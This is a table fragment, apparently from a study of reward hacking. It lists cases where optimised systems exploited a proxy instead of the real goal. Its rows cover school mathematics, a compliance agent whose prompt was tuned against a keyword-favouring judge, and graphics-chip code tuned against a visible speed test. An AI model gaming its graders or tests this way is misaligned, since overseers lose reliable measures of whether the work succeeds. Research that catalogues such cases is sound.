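| School mathematics | Weights | The model itself | No | Official answers | No |
| Wahi's compliance agent | Prompt | A judge that favoured keywords | Only through its verdicts | Precision in finding defects | No |
| Graphics-chip programs | Code | A visible speed test | Not applicable | Training speed of a whole model | Usually not |
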